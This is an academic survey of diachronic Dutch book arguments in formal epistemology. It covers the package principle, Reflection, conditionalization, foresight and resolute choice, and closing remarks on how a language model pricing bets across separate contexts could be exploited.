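This defence doesn't cover the agent we began with, for whom the whole is worth *more* than the parts, as Armendt acknowledges. The bet on "A or B" pays no more than the bet on A, and its only attraction is a better chance of winning. People sometimes overpay for one broad insurance policy compared with two narrow ones, but he doubts that such cases are common enough to undermine the Dutch book as an illustration of how beliefs guide choices. He is probably right, but an illustration is weaker than a proof, and he isn't trying to show that everyone must accept the Dutch book argument's conclusion.

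The principle is weakest for infinite sets. Hájek borrows a story from Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve can eat as many as she likes, but if she eats infinitely many she must leave the Garden. Taken individually, each piece is worth eating, but eating them all is a disaster. Rescorla assumed, for evidence of probability 0, that credences add up over an infinite list. The Dutch book against credences that violate this assumption requires infinitely many bets, so a rational agent might approve of each bet and reject the whole set.

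### The updating argument

Lewis's argument for conditionalization is much less vulnerable to this objection, because it starts with an agent whose present credences are coherent. If such an agent prices bets at their expected value, it already values a set of present bets at the sum of their separate values. The bettor can even avoid the question of whether the agent must accept the bets together by selling it a single bet.

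Take the agent that plans to have credence 0.6 in rain if the barometer falls, when its conditional credence is 0.8. In Skyrms's version the bettor sold it three bets for a total of $0.90. He could instead sell it one ticket for $0.90 that pays $1.20 if the barometer falls and it rains, $0.20 if the barometer falls and it stays dry, and $0.80 if the barometer does not fall. The agent's credences in these outcomes are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, so it values the ticket at

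0.4 × $1.20 + 0.1 × $0.20 + 0.5 × $0.80 = $0.90.

If the barometer falls, the bettor offers the agent $0.60 for a $1 bet on rain. The agent can consider this offer together with the ticket it already holds and still find it fair. Its credence in rain is now 0.6, so the ticket is worth 0.6 × $1.20 + 0.4 × $0.20 = $0.80, and selling the bet leaves it with exactly $0.80 whether or not it rains. It paid $0.90 for the ticket, so it has lost $0.10 without ever having to accept a set of bets merely because it accepted each one.

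Maher (1992), in *Diachronic Rationality*, merges the early bets in this way to show that the related argument for Reflection doesn't depend on the package principle, although he rejects the argument on other grounds. His example is someone who expects to misjudge their driving after ten drinks. Schwarz (2018), in *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument*, also thinks the package objection doesn't arise for conditionalization, and credits Skyrms with showing this.

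Hájek, by contrast, thinks the principle is harder to defend when the bets are spread over time. The agent makes the later bet in a changed world, and may properly revise its prices when it knows this. That is true, but the construction already allows for it, since the agent sells the later bet at its revised price. His point seems to bear more on whether tomorrow's prices show a fault in the agent today, which depends on how far a plan for updating commits the agent to following it.

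The updating argument is still indirectly vulnerable to Schick's objection. It applies to agents whose credences are already coherent, and if Schick is right, the synchronic argument hasn't shown that credences must be coherent. Skyrms (2006), in *Diachronic Coherence and Radical Probabilism*, instead takes coherence over time as fundamental, but he needs additional assumptions to recover additivity at a single time.

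### When prices differ from credences

Even for a single bet, the price an agent should pay may not match its credence. In Schwarz's example, an agent might have credence 0.9 in the proposition "I will not buy any bets today", but it would be foolish to pay anything for a bet on it, because buying the bet makes the proposition false. Hájek describes a similar problem for conditional bets. You may think that if the CIA were spying on you, you would probably never know. But you should still pay a high price for a bet that you will know, conditional on the spying, because learning that the condition holds means knowing about the spying.

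Buying one bet can also change what an agent will pay for another. An agent that has bet a large sum that it will buy no more bets today will not pay its usual price for another one. Hájek imagines being confident that Labour will win the next election and that his wife is in a good mood. She hates him betting on politics, so buying a bet on Labour makes him less confident that she is in a good mood.

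A defender of the Dutch book argument might restrict it to bets that don't interfere. Hájek objects that this would make the Dutch book theorem false, since an agent's incoherence could be limited to propositions where interference occurs. Schwarz answers that the probability axioms are supposed to be general, so if they hold for propositions without interference, they should hold for the rest. He adds that incoherence tends to spread, and that an agent would need rather contrived credences to confine it to the propositions with interference.

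The formula for a fair price has a less obvious gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Brian Hedden with noticing that the usual calculation assumes that credences in a claim and its negation add up to 1. The agent with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.5 in no rain violates this assumption. A $1 bet on rain at $0.60 has an expected value of zero if we weight the loss by 0.4, but the agent's credence in no rain is 0.5, which gives 0.6 × $0.40 − 0.5 × $0.60 = −$0.06. An agent that calculated this way would price the bet on rain at about $0.545 and the bet on no rain at about $0.455. These prices add up to $1, so there is no book against them, even though the agent's credences are incoherent.

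An agent can also decline to bet, and it expects to lose nothing by refusing an exactly fair bet. Stipulating that agents always accept fair bets would only give the argument a false premise, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes.

### Sure gains

Another objection is that reversing the trades gives an incoherent agent a sure gain. Hájek uses this to build a mirror image of the Dutch book argument, which he calls the Czech book argument. If an agent's prices are incoherent, some set of fair bets guarantees it a profit, and if they are coherent, none does. By the same reasoning as in the Dutch book argument, a rational agent ought to be *incoherent*.

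Hájek repairs the argument by counting favourable bets as well as exactly fair ones, so coherent agents can have sure gains too. But a coherent agent never accepts a set of bets that guarantees a loss, because each bet it accepts has an expected value of at least zero, and so does the set.

Allowing favourable bets also helps with an agent that refuses fair ones. Skyrms has the bettor pay a small premium on each transaction. At a cent per trade, each of the three trades becomes favourable by our incoherent agent's own credences, and the bettor still keeps 7 cents. This doesn't answer Schick's objection, because his agent can decline a set of trades that loses 7 cents as easily as one that loses 10.

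### Pricing one request at a time

Schwarz tries to avoid most of these difficulties by imagining a second agent that has the same credences as the first but cares only about the money it will make on the current transaction. This agent accepts every bet in the book and loses for certain. Its desires are odd but not irrational, and it maximises expected utility, so Schwarz concludes that the fault must lie in its credences, which the first agent shares. He isn't entirely happy with the argument, because an agent that doesn't care about its total wealth has no obvious reason to mind an overall loss.

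The difficulty is smaller if somebody else owns the money. Consider a program that quotes a price for each request without seeing any of the others. A customer buys bets on A and B from it in two separate sessions for $0.40 each, and sells it a bet on "A or B" in a third for $0.90. The program cannot evaluate the three bets together, and its owner loses 10 cents. The package principle describes how this program trades, so nobody has to defend it as a requirement of rationality. Skyrms's bookmaker, who buys and sells any quantity at his posted prices, trades in the same way. So would a language model that set each price in a fresh context, and researchers often test such models one question at a time.

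The owner could stop the losses by making the separate prices coherent. But it might be easier to give the program a record of its trades, so that it charges $0.50 for the bet on B once it has sold the bet on A, or refuses any trade that would guarantee a loss. Its credences could then stay at 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9. The record helps only if the program can detect that the bets are related, which is easy with the bets on Ann and Ben but harder when two contracts describe the same event in different words.

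## Whether an agent that foresees the book can escape it, 1984 to 1993

A record of past trades helps less against a book that runs over time. When the barometer falls, the agent that bought the ticket for $0.90 values it at $0.80. If it refuses to sell the last bet, its loss is no longer certain, but it still expects to lose 10 cents. To escape the book, the agent must predict, before the first trade, which bets the bettor will offer later and how it will itself respond to them.

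Philosophers first argued about foreseen exploitation of this kind in connection with the principle of Reflection:

P(A | you will later have credence r in A) = r.

### Trusting your later self

The statistician Michael Goldstein in 1983 and van Fraassen in 1984 claimed that rationality requires Reflection, which in effect requires you to treat your future self as an expert. If you think your future credence in rain tomorrow evening is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.4, your credence now should be 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6.

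Those are the numbers for our agent with the barometer if it conditionalizes. Suppose instead that its credence in rain will move to 0.6 if the barometer falls and to 0.4 otherwise. It will have credence 0.6 only if the barometer falls, so its present credence in rain, given that its later credence will be 0.6, is 0.8. This violates Reflection. Maher shows that anyone who satisfies Reflection will conditionalize on whatever they take themselves to have learned.

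Reflection also covers changes of mind that involve no new evidence. You may not know the square root of 289, but expect that if you thought about it for long enough, you would settle on the right number. Reflection requires you to trust that change in advance, but it also requires you to trust changes caused by alcohol, which is a problem for the principle.

In Maher's example, you are sure that you can't drive safely after ten drinks. You are also sure that, after ten drinks, you would be certain that you could. There is a 50% chance that you will have the ten drinks tonight. While you are sober, a bettor offers you a bet with these payoffs, in units of value to you:

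- you lose 1 if you don't have the drinks
- you win 2 if you have them and can't drive safely
- you lose 2 if you have them and can drive safely

You give the last possibility no credence, so the bet has an expected value of 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and you accept. If you then have the drinks, the bettor offers a second bet that pays you 1 if you can drive safely and costs you 3 if you can't. By then you are certain that you can, so you accept it too.

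| Outcome | First bet | Second bet | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drinks | −1 | No offer | −1 |
| Ten drinks, can't drive safely | +2 | −3 | −1 |
| Ten drinks, can drive safely | −2 | +1 | −1 |

The construction is Lewis's, except that the proposition "you will later have this credence" replaces the evidence e. If a sure loss of this kind is a sign of irrationality, then it is irrational to distrust, while sober, the judgements you would make when drunk.

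That is hard to believe, and it gets worse if you are certain that you will have the ten drinks (somebody may force them on you). Your credence now that you can drive safely after ten drinks then equals your credence given that you will later be sure of it, which Reflection sets at 1. So you should be sure now, while sober, that you can drive safely after ten drinks.

In another of Maher's cases, a drug will make you certain how a coin will land, but you can't tell in advance whether you will be certain of heads or tails. A bookmaker will pay you $1 if you call the toss correctly and take $2 if you don't. If you satisfy Reflection, you expect to win $1 by taking the drug and betting on your new conviction. In fact you would be guessing, and a guess at these odds loses 50 cents on average.

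Van Fraassen's defence in 1984 was that a credence is a kind of commitment. Saying that you might not marry someone even if you promised to would undermine your integrity, and he thought it equally bad to disown a credence you might come to have. Maher thinks disowning a future credence is more like saying that you would be foolish to make the promise, which you can say without expecting to break any promise you do make. You can also decline to agree now with what you would think when drunk, and there seems to be nothing dishonourable in that. Van Fraassen (1995) later answered the critics without relying on Dutch books.

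### Declining the first bet

If Reflection is not a requirement of rationality, something must be wrong with the betting argument for it. Isaac Levi had located the fault in 1987, and Maher set it out as a decision tree:

- Decline the first bet: 0
- Accept the first bet:
  - no drinks: −1
  - ten drinks, and the bettor offers the second bet:
    - you accept it: −1
    - you decline it: +2, by your sober credences

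While sober, you would like to accept the first bet and decline the second. But you know that you will accept the second if you get that far, so you can cross out the last line. Every remaining line under "Accept the first bet" ends in −1, so accepting the first bet is worth −1 to you. Declining it is worth 0, so you decline.

You can refuse the first bet even though your credences seem to favour it, because the prospect of the second bet reduces what the first is worth. Maher compares this to a tax. Suppose your credence in rain is 0.5, and someone offers you an even bet on it, but you will owe tax on any winnings and can't deduct a loss. You can turn the bet down without changing your mind about the rain, because the odds are no longer even after tax.

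What if you aren't sure that the second offer will come? Let s be your credence that the bettor will make it if you have the drinks. The first bet is then worth

0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × [s × (−1) + (1 − s) × 2] = 0.5 − 1.5s,

which is positive if s is below 1/3. In that case you should accept, and you may end up losing whatever your driving is like. But you took a favourable risk, and it went badly. Maher remarks that his neighbour could shoot him when he walks past the house, which doesn't make it irrational to go for a walk.

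Another possible repair is to claim that rational people never expect to make choices they now consider mistaken. Maher rejects this because a rational person might expect somebody to drug them. The repair also assumes more or less what the argument was supposed to prove, since forbidding people to expect such choices restates Reflection.

Maher thinks that Lewis's argument for conditionalization fails for the same reason. This matters more than the failure of the argument for Reflection, since few people would mind giving up Reflection. The agent with the barometer can foresee that buying today's bets will leave it 10 cents poorer whatever happens, so it refuses them and keeps its unusual updating rule. *Dutch Strategies for Diachronic Rules* (1992) describes the objection as the claim that these agents escape because they know about the Dutch book arguments.

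### The bettor who comes back

Skyrms replied in 1993 that the theorem contains no mistake. In Lewis's set-up, the agent posts its prices and honours them, and the bettor doesn't have to reveal his plans. But Skyrms thought the objection suggested an interesting, stricter test, in which the bettor must disclose his whole strategy in advance and the agent may use a decision tree before it trades. He argued that the agent fails this test too.

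His point is that Maher's tree assumes that the bettor goes home after a refusal. Nothing in the bettor's strategy requires this. He planned to offer the agent its new price for a bet on rain if the barometer fell, and he can do so whether or not the agent bought anything today. The value of refusing is therefore not zero, and the agent has to work it out:

1. The agent refuses today's three bets. The barometer falls, and its credence in rain moves to 0.6.
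2. The bettor offers $0.60 for a bet that pays $1 if it rains. By its new credence this is a fair price, so the agent sells.
3. Today, the agent's credence in rain given a fall is 0.8. It therefore expects to receive $0.60 and owe $0.80 on average, a loss of $0.20.
4. Its credence that the barometer will fall is 0.5, so refusing today has an expected value of 0.5 × (−$0.20) = −$0.10.

Buying today's bets loses the agent exactly $0.10, so it gains nothing by refusing them. In general, refusing has an expected cost of d × Pr(e), which equals the sure loss in Lewis's book.

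So far the agent is indifferent, but it prefers to buy today if the bettor pays it a one-cent premium on every trade. If it buys today, it collects three premiums, and a fourth if the barometer falls. This reduces its loss to 6 cents after a fall and 7 cents otherwise, or 6.5 cents on average. If it refuses today, it can collect only the premium on the later trade, which reduces its expected loss to 9.5 cents. Buying today is therefore 3 cents better by the agent's own calculation, even though the agent can see that buying guarantees a loss.

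Skyrms wrote about conditionalization, but Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, points out that the reply works as well for Reflection. Suppose the bettor will offer you the second bet after your ten drinks, whether or not you took the first bet while sober. If you decline the first bet, you have a 50% chance of accepting a second bet that you expect to cost you 3, so declining is worth −1.5, while accepting is worth −1. Taking the first bet is therefore better, as insurance against the bet you might accept when drunk, and the bettor doesn't need to offer a premium.

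Rabinowicz also notes that the agent can reach this conclusion without predicting its later choice. It only has to believe that today's decision will affect neither the later offer nor its response to that offer. Today's bets then add their own positive expected value, whatever happens later.

### Would he really come back?

A threat is credible only if the person making it would want to carry it out. Skyrms himself considered whether the bettor's plan might fail this test. If the agent has refused the early bets, the bettor can no longer complete his book, and he may have no reason to return.

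Skyrms answers by giving the bettor the same initial credences as the agent and supposing that the bettor conditionalizes. When the barometer falls, the bettor's credence in rain moves to 0.8. He can then pay $0.60 for a bet he values at $0.80, so he expects to gain $0.20 by coming back. He has no inside information, and he saw the same barometer as the agent.

Skyrms then treats the choice of an updating rule as the first move in a game between the agent and a bettor. If the agent chooses to conditionalize, the two agree on every price, and neither can expect to gain from a trade. If it chooses any other rule, the bettor expects to gain at its expense. Conditionalizing is therefore the only choice that the agent won't regret, judged by the credences it had when it chose.

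The bettor's return is credible, but he can no longer win in every outcome. To return, he must believe that rain is more likely than the agent's price implies and be willing to risk $0.60 on it. A bettor whose own credence in rain after a fall was 0.6 would not return.

### What refusal costs

The agent's two options have the same expected value before premiums, but they are not much alike:

| Outcome | Agent's credence today | Result if it buys today | Result if it refuses today |
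|---|---|---|---|
| Barometer falls, rain | 0.4 | −$0.10 | −$0.40 |
| Barometer falls, no rain | 0.1 | −$0.10 | +$0.60 |
| Barometer does not fall | 0.5 | −$0.10 | $0 |
| Expected value | | −$0.10 | −$0.10 |

An agent that refuses has a 60% chance, by its own credences, of losing nothing. It faces an expected loss but not a loss in every outcome, so there is no Dutch book against it. Skyrms showed that an agent maximising expected value won't refuse once the bettor adds a premium. An agent that gave special weight to avoiding a guaranteed loss could still refuse, accepting 3 cents of extra expected cost to avoid the Dutch book.

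The expected loss also depends on the agent's earlier credences in a way that the sure loss does not. Suppose the barometer falls on 500 days, and each time the agent refuses the early bets and then sells a $1 bet on rain for $0.60, taking in $300 in total. If it rains on 400 of those days, as its earlier credence of 0.8 would suggest, the agent pays out $400 and loses $100. If it rains on 300, it breaks even, and if it rains on 200, it makes $100. A conditionalizer with credence 0.8 would have turned down $0.60 each time and finished at zero, so the agent's supposedly defective rule does better than conditionalization if it rains on only 200 days.

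This considerably affects the prediction that exploitation will push agents towards Bayesian updating. An agent that accepts every bet in the book loses money whatever the weather does, so its loss comes from the mismatch between its credences and its updating rule. Once it refuses the early bets, it loses money over time only if its later prices are wrong about the weather. A conditionalizer with bad initial credences would lose money in the same way. Exploitation therefore pushes the agent towards accurate prices, which may or may not come from conditionalizing.

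### An agent that can bind itself

Skyrms's decision tree has no branch on which the agent refuses both today's bets and the later one. He writes, "Deciding now not to bet ever is not an option." The agent knows that it will find the later offer fair when it comes, and Skyrms assumes that it can do nothing now to change that.

The agent would lock away its money until it knew whether it had rained, if it could, because it would then lose nothing. By its own credences, the lock is worth up to 10 cents. If a friend agreed to hold the drinker's wallet during the evening, the drinker could take the first bet, avoid the second, and expect to gain 0.5. Without that help, accepting the first bet has an expected value of −1, so the drinker should be willing to pay the friend up to 1.5.

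In *Money Pumps and Diachronic Books* (2002), Levi used the missing branch to argue that the exploited agent has done nothing irrational. Someone who accepts a synchronic book could have refused every bet in it and been better off in every outcome, but the agent in Skyrms's tree never has that choice. It can only choose whether to buy today, and not buying is no better in expectation. Levi compares its loss to a tax on holding its credences.

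Rabinowicz accepts the point about the tree but considers a different agent, one that *could* settle today how it will respond to every offer but always decides about each bet when it comes. This agent is in the same position as someone who accepts a synchronic book by considering each bet separately. In his view, the betting arguments support only the conditional advice that agents who decide one bet at a time should conditionalize and satisfy Reflection, to protect themselves from people who exploit the habit. He thinks this advice has more force for bets spread over time than for simultaneous ones, because anyone can consider three bets on a table together, but few people can control what they will do next week.

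One way to get that control is what the philosopher Edward McClennen called resolute choice: making a plan and following it, even when a later offer looks attractive. A resolute agent with the barometer can decide today to sell no bets on rain tomorrow and then keep to its decision. It will have credence 0.6 and turn down a price of $0.61, which looks odd at the time, but it escapes the bettor without changing its updating rule. (The same questions about foresight and resolve arise for agents that trade goods instead of bets.)

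### Coherence at a price

Perhaps the easiest escape is to conditionalize. An agent that can choose its rule, and that now has credence 0.8 in rain given a fall, seems to have no reason to keep a rule that will lower it to 0.6. Maher partly agrees. He proves that, other things being equal, you can never expect to do better by choosing a course that will change your credences in violation of Reflection than by choosing one that won't. This explains why you shouldn't take the coin drug, which would give you credences that it is rational to distrust.

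It can be better to learn something and overreact to it than not to learn it, if those are the only choices. Suppose you have a 90% credence that a magician named Persi knows how his coin will land, but you know that once he tells you, you will be completely certain. That violates conditionalization, which would take you only to 0.9. The same bookmaker offers $1 for a correct call and charges $2 for a wrong one. If you talk to Persi, you expect to make 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70. If you don't, you won't bet and will make nothing.

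The drinker can't escape by choosing a better rule, because nobody chooses how alcohol affects their judgement. They can then satisfy Reflection only by changing their present credence, becoming sure while sober that ten drinks won't affect their driving. Skyrms considers the same move for Ulysses, who expects the Sirens' song to convince him that it is safe to sail closer. Ulysses could become certain in advance that it would be safe, so that his later change of mind counts as conditionalizing. Skyrms says that nothing in his argument implies Ulysses should do this. He adds that it would be an odd way to become coherent over time, because the first change, from doubt to certainty, would itself need a justification. He agrees with Maher that rationality does not require coherence in all circumstances, and that an agent must weigh its disadvantages against its benefits. Rabinowicz, in *Levi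 on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch Books*, makes the same concession in Levi's terms, saying that it is unreasonable to avoid the tax no matter what, and that Reflection is a clear case where paying it may be better.

Most writers want to keep conditionalization even if they give up Reflection. There have been several attempts to show why the betting argument for conditionalization should count and the one for Reflection should not, but *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* argues that a leading test for separating them fails.

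Foresight defeats a bettor who makes his later offers only to people who took the earlier ones. Against one who will trade with the agent anyway, it turns a certain loss into a risky one of the same expected size, and only some form of commitment or a better rule removes that expected loss. To use foresight, the agent has to know roughly how its credences will change, recognise the opening trades of a book among ordinary ones, and judge how likely the bettor is to return. It will accept the book if it is too trusting, and refuse worthwhile bets from honest customers if it is too suspicious. A program that prices each request without seeing the others can't do any of this.

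## What a sure loss over time shows about belief, from 1991

An agent that foresees a Dutch book may avoid losing money by refusing the early bets. On Ramsey and Skyrms's reading, the agent is still inconsistent, because it values the same thing in two ways and the bettor only exposes this. For the same reason, the rarity of clever bettors is not an objection to their reading.

Christensen (1996), in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, agrees that a Dutch book exposes an inconsistency, but thinks Ramsey and Skyrms are wrong to locate it in the agent's preferences between bets. Someone with beliefs but no preferences at all could still think it more likely that dinner will be sausages than that it will be sausages or pasta. Something is wrong with those beliefs, and it would be odd to say that the real problem is how this person would bet if they came to want anything.

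His own version has three steps:

1. Other things being equal, a credence justifies regarding a bet at the matching price as fair, whether or not the believer would take it.
2. If someone can work out from a set of prices alone how to inflict a sure loss, something is wrong with the prices.
3. If a single set of beliefs justifies each of those prices, something is wrong with the beliefs.

Christensen doesn't offer this as conclusive proof, and anyone who rejects the package principle will probably resist it. It also applies most naturally to beliefs held at one time, whereas the prices in a Dutch book over time come from two sets of beliefs, one held today and one held tomorrow.

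### A couple with one bank account

Christensen had already raised this difficulty in *Clever bookies and coherent beliefs* (1991). His example, quoted in full in Easwaran and Stern's *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*, is about a married couple out shopping. The husband's credence in rain is 0.25 and the wife's is 0.5. A bookie bets the husband $1 against his $3 that it will rain, then bets the wife $2 against her $2 that it won't. Each finds the bet fair.

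| Outcome | Husband | Wife | Couple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | −$3 | +$2 | −$1 |
| No rain | +$1 | −$2 | −$1 |

Few people would conclude that either spouse is irrational, or that married couples must agree about the weather. Christensen thinks the same holds for one person at two times, so someone who believes a thing on Monday and its opposite on Tuesday is no more inconsistent than two people who disagree.

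Lewis's book can also be used against the couple, which answers a defender of Lewis who could say the parallel is unfair because Lewis's bettor needs a plan made before the evidence comes in. Suppose the husband has the same credences as our agent with the barometer, including 0.8 in rain given a fall, and the wife will have credence 0.6 in rain if she sees it fall. The bettor sells him the $0.90 ticket today. If the barometer falls, the bettor pays her $0.60 tomorrow for a $1 bet on rain. The couple lose 10 cents whatever happens, yet neither seems to have made a mistake.

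### What one person owes to their later self

Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, answers that people need their beliefs at different times to fit together to draw inferences and make plans. A person's earlier and later selves should therefore cohere better than two strangers do. This allows changes of mind but rules out belief-revision policies that lead to changes the person now finds senseless.

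Skyrms and Armendt locate the inconsistency entirely in the present, between today's credences and today's rule for changing them. Christensen replies that, if they are right, the bettor shouldn't need to wait. In his example, he has credence 0.5 that his department will have dinner at a restaurant called Thong Thai, and credence 0.9 that he will enjoy the meal if it does. But his rule is to move only to 0.8 when he learns that they are going there. Lewis's bettor would place the last bet after he learns this. If he really endorses the rule, though, he should already regard that bet as fair on condition that they go to Thong Thai, so the bettor can offer all three bets at once:

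| Outcome | Bet at 0.9 on enjoying the meal | Bet on going to Thong Thai | Bet at 0.8 against enjoying the meal | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thong Thai, enjoys it | +$10 | +$5 | −$20 | −$5 |
| Thong Thai, doesn't enjoy it | −$90 | +$5 | +$80 | −$5 |
| Somewhere else | $0 | −$5 | $0 | −$5 |

This is a Dutch book against one person at one time, so the couple are no longer a counterexample. It also works even if he never learns where they are going.

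The argument's weak point is the word "endorses". Christensen imagines that hearing a friend was trying to quit smoking would make him confident, for purely emotional reasons, that the friend would succeed. He already has that disposition, but it gives him no reason to bet on the friend now, even on condition that the friend tries to quit. So the argument applies to people who think their rule is a reasonable response to the evidence, not to people who would merely end up following it. A learned system certainly has dispositions to respond to evidence, but it is much less clear whether it endorses any of them.

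One can also accept the parallel with the couple and draw the opposite conclusion. Easwaran and Stern quote Darrell Rowbottom, who points out that he and his wife discuss large investments before making them. He thinks a couple are being irrational if they share an account, can easily talk, and keep making bets that cancel each other out at a net loss.

Easwaran and Stern generalise this, holding that any group of people, or of one person's selves at different times, is under rational pressure to cohere if it shares some value and can coordinate. Suppose two congressmen from the same party have credences of 2/3 and 1/3 that the stock market will rise. Each can take a political gamble that is fair by his own credence, and together they can lose the party a point in the polls whatever the market does. Since they could coordinate, they should have talked first. But if one of them were instead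 a donor whom the law barred from coordinating with the other, the party would lose the same point without anyone being irrational.

One person at different times usually passes this test, because memory and intention connect one day to the next. Someone who can't remember last night, or who has converted to a new set of values, may fail it. Easwaran and Stern therefore think many agents should conditionalize, but not that everyone always should.

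### Incoherence and self-doubt

Briggs also wants to accept the Dutch book argument for conditionalization but reject the one for Reflection, and so distinguishes incoherence from self-doubt. It is incoherent to believe both that it is raining and that it isn't, but a person who believes "I have contradictory beliefs about the rain" is only doubting themselves, perhaps reasonably.

Briggs's suppositional test extends this distinction to bets. It takes the bets the agent actually accepts and considers how they would pay in other possible worlds, including worlds where the agent has different beliefs and accepts different bets. The agent is incoherent if the bets lose in all of these worlds, but if they lose only in worlds where the agent's beliefs would lead it to accept them, the Dutch book may show only self-doubt.

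Suppose the sober drinker who expects to misjudge their driving later has no drinks that evening. They have accepted only the first bet, and they lose 1. In a world where they have the ten drinks and can't drive safely, the same bet pays 2. The drinker is therefore merely self-doubting, because the bet doesn't lose in every world.

Briggs rules out the same escape for the agent with the barometer by adopting Lewis's assumption that the agent can't be mistaken about its evidence, and by counting only worlds in which what it has learned is true. Suppose the barometer stays up, so that the agent holds only its $0.90 ticket. The ticket would pay $1.20 in a world where the barometer falls and it rains, but the agent has learned that the barometer didn't fall, so that world doesn't count. In every remaining world, the ticket pays $0.80 and the agent loses 10 cents, so it is incoherent.

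Briggs keeps a corrected form of Reflection, in which you adjust your later credence for the error you expect it to contain. If you think a later credence of 0.6 in rain would be 0.2 too low, then your credence in rain now, supposing you will have that later credence, should be 0.8. If you are certain that you will conditionalize on true evidence, you expect no error and should obey the original Reflection.

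In *Diachronic Dutch book arguments*, the philosopher Anna Mahtani used the assumption about evidence to argue against the test. Suppose we add that at the end of the evening the drinker will know whether they are convinced that they can drive safely. Their state of mind is then part of their evidence, so if they stayed sober and unconvinced, Briggs has to ignore every world in which they became convinced. That includes the world where the first bet pays 2, so the bet now loses in every world that counts. Under the test, the drinker's reasonable self-doubt becomes incoherent just because they will know their own state of mind.

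Briggs accepted this result in a letter, which Mahtani quotes in an earlier version of the paper, *Diachronic Dutch Books*. Briggs argued in defence that an agent who might, for all it knows, fail to conditionalize falls short even if it happens to succeed. Mahtani thinks this asks too much, since someone who works quickly through a chess position, gets the right answer, and is confident but not certain of their reasoning is hardly incoherent. She seems to be right, and Briggs's concession also defeats the purpose of the test, which was to separate agents who fail to conditionalize from agents who merely suspect that they might. In 2012 she concluded that we should reject every Dutch book argument over time, including the one for conditionalization.

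### Loss under any interpretation

Three years later, Mahtani's *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* offered a replacement. Logicians call a set of sentences inconsistent if no interpretation of its non-logical words makes them all true. By analogy, she counts an agent as incoherent if it would accept bets that lose money under every interpretation. For example, if someone has a credence of 0.6 in "all whales are mammals" and 0.5 in its negation, a bookie who sees those credences can take 10 pence from them without knowing what the non-logical words mean.

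The bookie can't do this to someone who violates Reflection. Delia has credence 0.7 that kebabs are healthy, but suspects that by 10pm she will be drunk and have credence 0.9. The usual book costs her 4 pence. It includes an early bet that is cancelled unless her "credence" at 10pm is 0.9, and a late bet that the bookie offers only if he sees 0.9 on his list. If "credence" meant something else, the early bet could be cancelled while the late one stood, and Delia could gain 6 pence.

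Fred is a student who has credence 0.7 in a hypothesis given a certain experimental result, but will get excited and move to 0.9 if he sees that result. None of his bets is about his own credences, and Mahtani finds that he loses 4 pence under every interpretation. This finding seems to depend on Lewis's assumption again. Suppose Fred becomes certain of the sentence that describes the result, and we reinterpret that sentence so that it is false. His early bet is then called off but his late bet stands, and he can finish 6 pence ahead, as Delia can. Mahtani avoids this outcome only by assuming that the sentence Fred learns is true under every interpretation.

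She leaves open whether the Dutch book argument for conditionalization succeeds, but for a different reason. Conditionalization seems to make it incoherent to forget what you had for dinner a year ago, and she isn't sure the bookie should know how an agent will respond to evidence when the agent may also forget some of that evidence.

Pust (2021), in *Dutch Books and Logical Form*, argues that her account fails to support some very plausible requirements of coherence and doesn't refute the argument for Reflection. Rescorla's objection in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* is simpler. He argues that people bet on propositions, not on uninterpreted sentences, so what a sentence might have meant doesn't affect whether a bet on it must lose.

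### Bettors who make mistakes

Rescorla keeps the meanings fixed and lets everybody make mistakes. The bettor in the argument for Reflection has to offer the last bet exactly when the agent has the predicted credence. Suppose the drinker has the ten drinks and can't drive safely, but the bettor thinks the drinker is still unconvinced and goes home without offering the last bet. The drinker then keeps the 2 they won on the first bet.

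Lewis's book can also fail to guarantee a loss when there are mistakes. If the agent and the bettor both become certain that the barometer has fallen when it hasn't, and the day stays dry, the agent finishes 50 cents ahead. Rescorla can repair the book by having the bettor offer the last bet whatever either of them believes, on the condition that it is off unless the barometer really fell. An agent that is certain of a fall will still sell at $0.60. If the agent is certain there was no fall, it will accept the same price because it expects the bet to be off. The agent now loses 10 cents in every case, even when both parties have misread the barometer.

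No such repair is possible for Reflection. Rescorla proves that no bettor can guarantee a loss for an agent that has coherent credences and conditionalizes on whichever item of a partition it becomes certain of, even if the agent violates Reflection. The result depends on allowing the agent to be wrong about its own credences. For example, suppose its credence in rain, conditional on its later credence in rain being 0.6, is 0.8. If it later becomes certain that its credence is 0.6, conditionalizing sets its credence in rain to 0.8, so that certainty is mistaken.

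People do make such mistakes. Rescorla grants that there may be a good Dutch book argument for a version of Reflection restricted to agents that could rule them out, but he says no such agents exist. A program that can read its own stored prices might come closer to being one than a person does. Rescorla claims only that the argument for conditionalization doesn't also support Reflection, not that the argument succeeds.

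### One model in many contexts

Christensen's question also applies to language models, although neither he nor the critics above discuss them. If a company's model trades on a credence in rain of 0.25 in one context and 0.5 in another, a customer can do to the company what the bookie did to the couple. (The philosopher Simon Goldstein distinguishes the model from the context as candidates for being the agent.)

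By Easwaran and Stern's standard, whether this is irrational depends on whether the contexts share a goal and can coordinate. They are spending the same owner's money, but they can't communicate. Easwaran and Stern give another example that is similar, in which two mathematicians are working on the same problem in 1965, one in Berkeley and one in Leningrad. Each is confident of one half of the solution, but the Cold War keeps them from comparing notes. Easwaran and Stern consider this tragic but not irrational. Unlike the mathematicians, the contexts run on the same trained model, so a developer can coordinate them in advance by training the model to give the same answer to the same question.

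That wouldn't help when the contexts have different evidence. Suppose two contexts both start with credence 0.6 in rain and both conditionalize perfectly, but only one knows whether the barometer fell. If it did, the informed context prices a $1 bet on rain at $0.80. A customer can buy the bet from the uninformed context for $0.60 and sell it to the informed one for $0.80. If the barometer didn't fall, the informed price is $0.40, and the customer does the reverse. The company loses 20 cents either way.

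A single agent that conditionalizes avoids this loss, because nobody can trade at its old price once it has seen the barometer. The company can still lose money even if the model is an ideal Bayesian in every context. To stop the losses, it would have to share information between contexts or restrict who can trade with them.

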